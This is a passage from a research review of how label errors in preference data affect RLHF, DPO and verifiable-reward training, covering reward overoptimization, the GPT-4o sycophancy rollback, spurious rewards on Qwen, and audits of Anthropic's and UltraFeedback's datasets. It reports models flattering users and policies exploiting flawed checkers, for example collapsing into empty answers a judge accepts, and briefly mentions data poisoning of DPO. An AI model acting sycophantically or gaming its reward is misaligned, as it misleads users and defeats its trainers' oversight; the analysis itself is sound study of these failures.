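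For an implicit reward, the change also depends on which tokens the two answers share. If the chosen answer recommends "minus 18 degrees", training makes "minus" more probable at that point, partly by making other ways to begin the same advice less probable, such as the "eighteen" in "eighteen below zero". Training on a correct label can therefore lower the reward of an answer that gives the same advice in different words.

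In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Implicit rewards and separate reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%. In a more realistic test with six models trained on UltraFeedback, implicit rewards were less accurate than separate reward models on ordinary test pairs and lost to them more often when the answers were paraphrased or translated. Implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code, so their weakness is specific to changes of wording.

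These experiments had no deliberate label errors, but the mechanism suggests how errors would behave. If one label wrongly favours the zero-degree freezer answer and fifty correct labels favour colder settings in other words, all fifty affect the same judgement in a reward model and can outweigh the error. In a policy trained with DPO, they correct the error only to the extent that their wording overlaps with it, which is consistent with how easily DPO memorised random labels. But a reward model applies a wrong judgement across different wordings just as easily, including to answers generated after the labelling.

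## What online training does with faulty feedback

A reward model partly averages out independent label errors. But the policy then learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, so a mistake that many labels share can come to dominate the policy's answers.

### How an error reaches the policy

Suppose 400 comparisons bear on whether a household freezer should be at minus 18 degrees, and annotators mislabel 20% of them at random. About 320 labels will be right, give or take 8, so a reward model that treats these pairs alike has practically no chance of learning the wrong answer. Suppose instead that the annotators read quickly and favour whichever answer sounds more confident. More labels from the same people wouldn't correct that bias, and checking whether annotators agree wouldn't reveal it, because they do agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that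 annotators who work under the same conditions may share a bias that agreement-based quality control leaves in place.

A shared error that barely affects the labels can still change the policy a lot. If the reward model overrates confident wording by 0.3, an even choice between two answers becomes a 57–43 split in favor of the confidently worded one, which is easy to miss. At $\beta=0.05$, however, the same error makes the odds of confident wording under PPO's ideal policy $e^{0.3/\beta}=e^{6}$, or about 400, times those under the reference model. If 1% of the reference model's answers have this wording, about 80% of the ideal policy's answers will.

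*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when this happens for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Let $q$ be the share of answers that endorse a user's false claim, and let $\eta=1/\beta$ measure how hard training optimizes the reward. For policies of the form $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\eta r}$, rescaled to sum to one,

$$\frac{dq}{d\eta}=q(1-q)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{endorse}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\big),$$

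where the bars denote average rewards for answers that endorse the claim and answers that correct it. If endorsing answers score higher on average, more optimization produces more of them. The paper's analysis of the reward assumes unlimited comparisons, so random label errors play no part in it. A steady preference among annotators is enough.

DPO has the same ideal policy, so with enough data it would also amplify the bias. But PPO trains on new answers, so it can also find overrated text that no annotator ever compared.

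### Optimizing past the peak

In their 2022 experiments with a gold reward model, Gao and colleagues found a formula for what happens as a policy optimizes an imperfect reward. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and its training data, among other things. The gold score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value when $d$ is $e$ times as large. A policy that drifts to about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak has therefore lost everything it gained. In that setup, a KL penalty could limit how far the policy drifted. At a given distance, it raised the score from the imperfect reward model but brought no measurable improvement in the gold score.

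Two years later, Rafailov and colleagues fitted the same formula to policies trained with DPO and related methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the objective for answer length didn't fix overoptimization and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the number of comparisons to the picture. With a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, performance grew roughly in proportion to

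$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Once $K$ passes a level set by $\log M$, further optimization gains nothing. Raising that ceiling is expensive, since going from 10,000 comparisons to a million lifts it by only about 22%. The formula continued to fit when the researchers varied the noise, but it describes learning from a gold model's judgements and not from annotators who share a bias.

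### A reversed sign and a shared shortcut in GPT-2

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an early use of this method at OpenAI. People chose the most positive of four continuations of a book excerpt. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used PPO to train the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 against it. With 5,000 choices as training data, the trained model produced text that people preferred to the original model's in nearly nine cases out of ten.

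In one run, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language while it was optimized to produce the lowest-rated text. The ideal policy under both reversals is the reference model reweighted by $e^{-r/\beta}$. OpenAI's instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

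The people's judgements were not at fault here. Unlike random flips, a complete reversal preserves all the information in the labels. A more accurate reward model would have made the outcome worse, because it would have identified more precisely what people disliked. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeler halt a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can, which implies that labelers could see the output during training. If the reward model was also being retrained on their answers, each low rating would have helped the policy find more text of the same kind.

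The failure in the paper's summarisation experiments was less obvious. After training with 60,000 human labels, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit comparisons and 84% of news comparisons. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and nobody had told the labelers to penalise it. But Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it was a quick test of accuracy. Retraining the reward model 19 times on fresh labels during the run didn't correct the problem, since the same workforce supplied the new labels.

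Their agreement figures fit the idea of a shared shortcut. Two people choosing at random among four options would agree 25% of the time:

| Who is compared | Positive continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A labeler and an author of the paper | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

Labelers whose mistakes are independent should agree with a careful judge at least as often as with each other. They did on the continuations, where training worked well with few labels, but on the summaries they agreed more with each other than with the researchers. This comparison uses 100 questions per task, so it is suggestive at best, but the researchers could have made it before training any policy.

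### User approval and GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreement. OpenAI had earlier said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

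An example with invented numbers illustrates how a useful signal could do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, while the thumbs data scores it 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.2 on the thumbs data, the flattering answer scores 0.14 lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.02 higher. The change in the score is modest, but it reverses which answer training favors, and further optimization widens the effect.

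Most of these ratings were probably intentional. Users may have sincerely liked the answers, but their approval was a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted the model to do. Testing missed the problem partly for the same reason. OpenAI's A/B tests tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well.

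OpenAI's account supports user feedback as one plausible cause of the change. But the company hasn't published the weights, the ratings or a training run without the new signal, so nobody outside it can say how much of the change the feedback caused.

### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks each answer, typically giving 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced that check with progressively worse ones while using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's language model for math. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

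| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the wrong-answer and random rewards, or got worse. On AIME 2025, which was held after the models' training data cutoff, rewards other than the correct-answer reward changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

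Random rewards contain no information about which answer is right, and GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers, so the expected update should be zero. Shao and colleagues trace the gains from random rewards to clipping, the rule that limits how much each update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% reaches its ceiling at 1.2%, while a token at 90% never reaches its ceiling because that would be 108%. Updates can therefore reinforce habits that are already common. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, without being able to run it, and solved more problems when it did. Random rewards raised that share to 95.6%. Without clipping, they didn't reliably produce the same gains, and performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance.

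In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation, that the test problems had leaked into Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released later, Qwen's rate was zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards brought steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt's format, since the untrained model did about as well when they removed the chat template.

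The leak is hard to dispute, but it may not explain everything. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that spurious rewards can help even without contamination, and note that their training datasets aren't among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. That addresses whether the training problems leaked, but Wu and colleagues' strongest evidence is about leaked test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that two checkpoints of OLMo-2 responded differently to the same answers and the same random rewards, which suggests that the effect depends on what the starting model can already do. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that Qwen's large gains from random rewards don't reflect real improvements in capability.

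Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, separately challenged the wrong-answer result. They rechecked the "incorrect" answers and found that at least 16% were correct. After they removed these, training on wrong answers gave a MATH-500 score 9 points below training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding any boxed answer. Using random integers as the answer key left the model below its starting point. This doesn't contradict the coin-toss result, because a random key rewards particular wrong numbers, while a coin toss assigns rewards regardless of the answer.

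### Errors in automatic checkers

The Qwen results describe an extreme case; ordinary checkers are right most of the time. Let $J$ be the share of correct answers that a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In the simplified model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), learning continues at a reduced speed while $J$ is positive and reverses when $J$ is negative. A checker that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.5. If a checker's verdicts flip at rate $\varepsilon$ in both directions, $J$ is $1-2\varepsilon$, the same factor that applies to uniform flips in preference labels.

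Experiments on programming problems reproduced the boundary at $J = 0$. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, also cites a case where Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where $J$ is still 0.4, so the rule leaves out something about the model. Slower learning also lowers the final score if training stops on schedule.

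Consistent errors can do far more damage at the same or lower rates. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker on arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the faulty rule applied only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting it. The probable reason is that a model exploits an error only when doing so yields more reward than solving the problems, and writing "python" then yielded half a point on average, less than a model gets by solving most of them.

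To exploit a flaw in the feedback, the policy has to come across it. Gupta and Joshi describe 10 training runs on mathematics problems that used a language-model judge and differed only in their random seed. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. An audit of the judge on ordinary answers before training could have missed this flaw, because ordinary answers are seldom empty.

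Wrong answer keys fall between these cases. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent mistakes. With up to 30% replaced, most results stayed close to those with clean answers, and Qwen tolerated 70% on mathematics and science. Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers and 9.8 points with 100%, and no level that was harmless. At low rates, the two findings differ more in how they are described than in substance, because a loss of a point or two can be called either robustness or measurable harm.

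Human errors did more harm. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries, found mistakes in 62% of them, and corrected them. Training on the corrected examples raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters. A method designed to correct for random noise didn't consistently help, which would be expected if mistakes are more common in some kinds of question than in others.

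### Which errors shrink and which grow

Online training dampens errors that are independent of the answer's content if the reward model has enough labels to average them out. With too few labels, the reward model can turn random flips into a consistent bias, which probably explains why iterative DPO collapses when 45% of labels are flipped. Whether the errors that reach the policy are random therefore depends on the reward model as well as the annotators.

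Online training amplifies feedback errors that favour something the policy can easily produce, such as agreement, copied sentences or a particular word. The flip rate is a poor guide to this danger, because an error affecting 5% of labels may be harmless if it is scattered but serious if it always favours the same kind of answer. Offline training also learns such a preference, but the policy doesn't generate new examples of it to be rewarded.

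Deliberate corruption complicates this comparison because it introduces consistent errors, and DPO seems more sensitive to these than PPO. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that corrupting as little as 0.5% of the data changed the behaviour of DPO-trained models, whereas PPO-based methods required at least 4%. The two figures come from different studies, so their ratio doesn't measure how much more sensitive DPO is.

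Most of the evidence from RLVR also comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, the family in which even random rewards appeared to improve mathematical performance. And a checker's errors reach the policy directly, whereas a reward model can average out annotators' errors. The RLVR results are therefore better evidence about how policies exploit a faulty reward than about how many wrong preference labels a reward model can tolerate.

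## Label errors found in two widely used datasets

People chose the better answers in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, and GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback. Checks of the two datasets found disagreement with about a quarter of the labels in each. That rate is within the range tested in experiments that flip labels, but a disputed label isn't always wrong, because some pairs have no better answer and careful people prefer different answers in others. The share of disputed labels that are errors depends on what each check compared the labels with.

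### Anthropic's dialogues on a second look

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built the dataset. Crowdworkers talked to a language model and picked one of two answers at each turn. The data has one part for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The two aims can conflict, which is why *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) used only the helpful part. Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmless. Its researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators.

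In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for doubtful labels without having people reread the pairs. They trained ten reward models on the dataset, subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's for each pair, and averaged the result across the models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, which means the models scored the rejected answer higher on average despite being trained on these labels.

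A negative gap shows that a label fits badly with the rest of the dataset. An isolated misclick will often produce a negative gap, but an error that many workers share won't, because the reward models learn it. The method can also flag a sincere choice merely because few other workers would have made it.

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, relabelled 160 pairs, 80 drawn at random from the helpful part of the dataset and 80 from the harmless part. Three members of their laboratory judged each pair and wrote down their reasons. They could pick a winner or answer "both are good" or "both are bad", and the majority verdict became the label. In 25% of the pairs, about 40, the majority preferred the answer that the original worker had rejected. In another 25% the majority called both answers bad, and in fewer than 5% all three gave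 different verdicts.

With 160 pairs, the margin of error on the first figure, 25%, is about 7 points either way. The figure also understates how often the original label was wrong when one answer was clearly better, because the sample includes pairs with two bad answers. Without those pairs, at most 75% of the sample remains, so the laboratory disagreed with at least a third of the remaining labels. That is close to the 37% rate at which Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers disagreed.

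Yeh and colleagues then sorted the reasons for unreliable labels into six groups. The table shows each group's share of the pairs with poor agreement among the three annotators, and its share of the pairs they judged to have two bad answers.

| Problem | Example from the dataset | Low agreement | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake | The user wants more ideas for dates; the chosen answer only discusses board games | 2% | 0% |
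| Subjective question or missing context | Legoland or shopping as a tip for San Diego | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | A question about the user's needs or an immediate recommendation | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | Two unhelpful answers about meeting people, one perhaps slightly better | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful advice in both | Two answers that go along with a planned burglary | 0% | 39% |
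| False or irrelevant content in both | Two answers that fail to understand a joke | 4% | 36% |

The 2% in the first row covers only the pairs on which the three annotators disagreed, so it isn't the rate of mistakes in the whole dataset. When the original worker made an obvious mistake, the annotators would usually agree with each other and contradict the label, so the pair would fall in the 25% where they preferred the rejected answer. The paper doesn't break down the causes for that group. The column does show that when careful people disagree about a pair, a careless mistake is rarely the reason.

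Relabelling cannot repair the pairs in the last two rows. The original workers had no "both are bad" option, so they had to pick one of two answers that help with a burglary, and DPO treats that pick like any other label. Some prompts were also flawed. Yeh and colleagues found users asking the model to guess their eye colour, and they point out that a bad answer early in a conversation becomes part of the prompt for every later turn.

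### From agreement to an error rate

Developers often know how frequently two annotators agree but not how frequently either is right. Under strong assumptions, the first number determines the second. Suppose every pair has one correct label and two annotators each get it wrong with probability $e$, independently of one another. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

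$$A=(1-e)^2+e^2=1-2e+2e^2.$$

Doubling this and subtracting one gives $2A-1=(1-2e)^2$. If the annotators do better than chance, $e$ is below one half, and the solution is

$$e=\frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

InstructGPT's 73% agreement implies an error rate of about 16%, and Anthropic's 63% implies about 25%. The second figure needs more care, because it compares crowdworkers with researchers, who were probably not equally accurate. If the researchers' error rate is $r$, the workers' is

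$$e=\frac{1-r-A}{1-2r}.$$

If the researchers never err, the workers' estimated error rate is 37%. If the researchers err on 10% of pairs, the estimate is 34%. It falls to 25% only if the researchers err as often as the workers.

Shared mistakes distort the result in the other direction, because the formula counts agreement on a wrong label as evidence of accuracy.

### Disagreement without mistakes

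The larger problem is that the formula assumes every pair has one correct label. Suppose two answers to the freezer question both recommend minus 18 degrees, but one gives only the number and the other adds a paragraph on how long food keeps. If 60% of people prefer the short answer and nobody makes a mistake, two annotators agree with probability $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$. The formula converts this into an error rate of 40%. That is the share of people who chose the longer answer, and the formula gives the same result whether they misread the question or wanted more detail.

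Averaging agreement over a dataset makes it harder to tell errors from differences of opinion. An agreement rate of 73% could come from annotators who each mislabel 16% of all pairs, or from a dataset in which everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs, opinion is evenly split on the other 54%, and no one makes mistakes. Relabelling would correct errors in the first case but replace one legitimate opinion with another in the second.

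A developer who confuses label errors with genuine disagreement can make training worse. The rDPO loss corrects for random label flips, and at a flip rate of 16% it treats an observed 60–40 split as a true split of about 65–35. If annotators really were split 60–40, this correction overstates support for the majority's view.

In the sample that Yeh and colleagues relabelled, subjective questions, different criteria and different thresholds together explained 94% of the pairs with low agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reached a similar conclusion using other human-labelled datasets. It traced disagreements to four broad causes: underspecified tasks, response style, views on when a model should refuse, and annotation errors. Most of the disagreements it found didn't fit the usual assumption in reward modelling that disagreement is noise.

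An annotator may also have had no preference to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that people routinely answer questions on which they have no opinion. The paper argues that many preference labels are answers of this kind. It also argues that researchers should establish whether annotators have stable preferences before building a reward model for each one, because methods for respecting diverse values would otherwise treat arbitrary clicks as values.

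Raters may have no preference between two responses if their judgement changes with how the question is asked. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared rating two responses separately with ranking them side by side. It used 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo and 500 by people, and found that about 60% of the feedback could give contradictory preferences depending on the method. Many of these contradictions are probably milder than a reversal, with a tie under one method and a winner under the other.

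People in that study called the two answers equal in 31% of rankings and 41% of ratings. In a dataset that doesn't allow ties, two annotators who each tossed a coin on the same 31% of pairs would disagree on about 15% of all pairs without either making a mistake. Asking the same person again would help to tell a coin toss from a firm minority preference, since someone with a firm preference will usually repeat the choice.

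### What published noise rates compare

In their study of flipped labels, Gao and colleagues collected noise rates from earlier papers and put the usual range at 20–40%. They define noise as disagreement with the truth, such as an expert's preference, but most of the rates they collected measure disagreement between two imperfect sets of labels.

| Who judged | Dataset | Disagreement | Compared with |
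|---|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench, a set of two-turn test questions | 19–37% | Other people |
| Language models | MT-Bench | 15–34% | People |
| Language models | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% | Users' votes |
| Language models | Reddit summaries | 22% | Human labels |
| Language models | Anthropic's dialogues | about 30% | Human labels |
| Language models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% | Human labels |
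| Reward models | Reddit summaries | 21–27% | Human labels |
| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% | Votes on Reddit |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% | Human labels |
| Reward models | WebGPT | 35% | Human labels |

The range in the table's first row, 19–37%, depends on whether ties are counted. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that two people agreed on 81% of comparisons without ties and 63% with ties, so they disagreed on 19% and 37%. At most one person is wrong in each disagreement, and the formula converts the 19% disagreement rate into an error rate of about 11% per person.

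The reward-model rows have a related flaw. Suppose a reward model disagrees with 25% of a dataset's labels, and 16% of those labels are wrong. If the two sets of errors are independent, the model is wrong on only about 13% of pairs. If it was trained on similar labels, it probably shares some of their errors, and its true error rate is higher. The disagreement rate alone doesn't determine the error rate of either the labels or the model, so "20–40% noise" is a poor value to use in a loss that takes a flip rate as input.

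### Top marks for bad answers in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback uses GPT-4 instead of crowdworkers to rate answers. It has about 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four language models out of a pool of 17. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* describes how GPT-4 rated every answer separately for helpfulness, instruction-following, truthfulness and honesty, and explained its ratings. GPT-4 also wrote a critique of each answer with an overall score out of 10.

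Hugging Face used the overall scores to make preference pairs for Zephyr, the model that popularised offline DPO. It used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and picked the rejected response at random from the other three.

In late 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted these pairs by the score of the chosen answer and read the ones at the top. According to its card for the revised dataset, some answers with a perfect 10 had strongly negative critiques. Argilla found hundreds of such cases, then narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. It reported the error to UltraFeedback's developers, who corrected the overall scores that December.

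If each example belonged to a different prompt, the error affected about 3% of the dataset. But it did more damage to each affected pair than a random flip, which swaps two answers that may be almost equally good. The rule for building pairs chose the answer with the highest score, so it favored answers whose scores were too high by mistake. A false 10 put a bad answer above every rival with a lower score, and that answer was chosen nearly every time.

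Argilla then trained its own model, Notus, on pairs built from the average of the four separate ratings. Its model card describes the preference data as the only difference from Zephyr. Using the average changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts. Notus scored 91.4% on AlpacaEval and 7.30 on MT-Bench, compared with 90.6% and 7.34 for Zephyr.

This doesn't isolate the effect of the faulty scores, because Argilla changed the rule for every prompt, not just for the 2,000 bad examples. An error in 3% of the pairs would also be hard to see on these benchmarks, since the first 10% of random flips reduced performance only slightly in the controlled experiments. More strikingly, the chosen answer changed on half of the prompts, even though both sets of scores came from the same GPT-4 reading the same answers. Picking one of the four answers at random would have changed 75% of the choices,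 so the two rules agreed well above chance, but the label still depended heavily on which score the developer used.

Part of the explanation may be that many of the answers were close in quality. Yeh and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4 was asked several times to choose between two subtly different answers and picked each about half the time. Language models, like people, can label close pairs arbitrarily.

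### Reversed pairs in five open datasets

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked the labels in UltraFeedback and four other public datasets using FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In four of the five datasets, FsfairX scored the rejected answer higher in 20–30% of pairs. UltraFeedback was one of the four, and its share was about 25%, far more than the 2023 scoring error could account for.

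Djuhera and colleagues call the reward model FsfairX independent, but its training data included both UltraFeedback and Anthropic's dialogues. This probably made it more likely to agree with UltraFeedback's labels, right or wrong, so some errors may have gone unnoticed. FsfairX also makes mistakes, which can make correct labels look reversed. If the labels and the model were equally accurate and erred independently, 75% agreement would imply that about 15% of the labels are wrong. A second reward model, Skywork, gave a broadly similar spread of score gaps on two of the datasets, but it produced more strongly negative gaps, so the two models may not have disagreed with the same labels.

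Djuhera and colleagues cite 59–68% agreement between UltraFeedback's preferences and human judges. This is 7 to 16 points below the 75% they measured, though they regard the figures as close. Under the formula, this agreement corresponds to an error rate of 20–29%. The earlier objection applies here too, since some of the human judges will have used different criteria from GPT-4.

Djuhera and colleagues tested whether the disputed pairs did harm by removing them from each dataset and training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the remaining pairs with DPO, after the same initial fine-tuning. The table shows the change in average score over 14 benchmarks, in points.

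| Dataset | How the labels arose | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO (273,000 pairs) | Mixture of several sources, including UltraFeedback | +0.98 | +0.92 |
| UltraFeedback (over 60,000) | GPT-4's scores | +1.46 | +0.65 |
| ORPO (44,000) | High-scoring pairs from open collections | +0.87 | +0.57 |
| HelpSteer (11,000 prompts) | Average of people's ratings | +0.92 | +1.54 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs (over 55,000) | Working code against a copy with bugs added | +0.46 | +0.71 |

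Every average score rose, although each filtered dataset was smaller. The benchmarks don't use FsfairX, so the gains can't come from using the same reward model to filter the data and score the results. They are good evidence that the disputed pairs were less useful for training than the rest.

The gains are weaker evidence that the disputed labels were wrong. In Code-Preference-Pairs, the dataset's author deliberately put bugs into the rejected versions, so most of the labels should be right. As expected, FsfairX's scores contradicted fewer labels there than in the other datasets. Yet removing the pairs with contradicted labels still raised the averages by 0.5 and 0.7 points. Some of those pairs contained the same working code with and without comments, so the gain may come from dropping near-ties. The study includes no run that removes the same number of pairs at random, and it gives only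 one score for each setting, so it is hard to say how much of a one-point gain is due to better labels.

Llama-3.3-70B rated more than 75% of the prompts good or excellent in every dataset except HelpSteer, where it rated 35% average or worse. In most of the datasets, the chosen answers to better prompts had higher reward scores. This fits the eye-colour example from Anthropic's dialogues, though a higher score for the chosen answer doesn't by itself show that the label is more reliable.

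### How the UltraMix recipe works

Djuhera and colleagues went on to build a new dataset, UltraMix, from the best parts of all five. The recipe has five steps:

1. Keep pairs whose prompt is good or excellent, whose question is harder than "very easy", and whose chosen answer has the higher reward score.
2. In each dataset, drop the quarter of the remaining pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen answers. For the code dataset, keep only the top fifth, so that code doesn't dominate.
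3. Remove repeated prompts, which leaves about 170,000 pairs.
4. Add 17,000 mathematics and code pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher.
5. Add 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high reward scores, even if the prompt is only average.

After the first two steps, the 170,000-pair version did worse than TuluDPO on both coding benchmarks and on following instructions, apparently because strict filtering had removed too many useful pairs of those kinds. The last two steps correct this. The final dataset, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. About 81% of its pairs come from TuluDPO, so it is mostly a filtered version of that dataset.

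The next table compares average benchmark scores for the complete recipe, its earlier versions and versions with steps left out.

| Training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO without reversed pairs | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| Recipe reduced to the reward-order filter | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Recipe reduced to the prompt-quality filter | 53.29 | 58.18 |
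| Recipe without the reward-order filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Leaving the reward-order filter out of the recipe lowered performance by about 3.2 points with either model, and the result was worse than TuluDPO. Reversed pairs therefore matter even after the other filters have been applied. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that no single filter is enough, since neither reduced recipe beat TuluDPO.

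Removing reversed pairs from TuluDPO alone, however, produced a dataset that beat the original and matched or exceeded the first version of UltraMix. The same filter failed only when applied to the five-dataset pool, probably because of the pool's mixture of subjects. Llama scored 22.8 on the MATH benchmark with the filtered TuluDPO but 13.8 with the filtered pool, barely above its 12.1 before preference training. Reversed labels can't explain that drop, because the filter had removed them in both cases. A developer who already has a well-balanced dataset can get roughly 40–50% of UltraMix's gain over TuluDPO by removing reversed pairs, using one reward model and no further curation.

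UltraMix also beat TuluDPO on six other models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, by 1.1 to 1.9 points. The overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance because it was consistent across eight models, but chance is harder to rule out for the individual steps. The final 3,000 pairs, under 2% of the dataset, supposedly raised the averages by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. That is a large effect for so little data, and it was measured in single training runs.

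One of the paper's comparisons is also unusable as printed. It compares UltraMix with a filter that keeps only pairs with wide reward gaps, used alone and combined with the prompt-quality filter. The combination's scores exactly match those of the 170,000-pair UltraMix on all 14 benchmarks for both models, so one set is presumably a copy of the other. A separate test on the newer HelpSteer3 dataset doesn't have this problem. In that test, keeping only pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher raised the reported averages by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen.

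## Weak answers in a reliable order: when poor data still works

Mediocre answers can make useful preference data if one answer in each pair is usually better than the other. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs generated by two smaller models and matched the results of training on a dataset labelled by GPT-4o. But DPO can damage a model when both answers in a pair are good but too similar.

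### Pairs written by two small models

Geng and colleagues started from Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for post-training Llama 3 models. Its preference data covers 271,000 prompts. Large models answer each prompt, GPT-4o scores the answers for about $10,000 in total, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one. They always counted the larger model's answer as better, so nobody judged the answers. They built two more datasets this way and trained on each with DPO. The table shows average scores over 11 benchmarks.

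| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Rejected model's own score | Tülu after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
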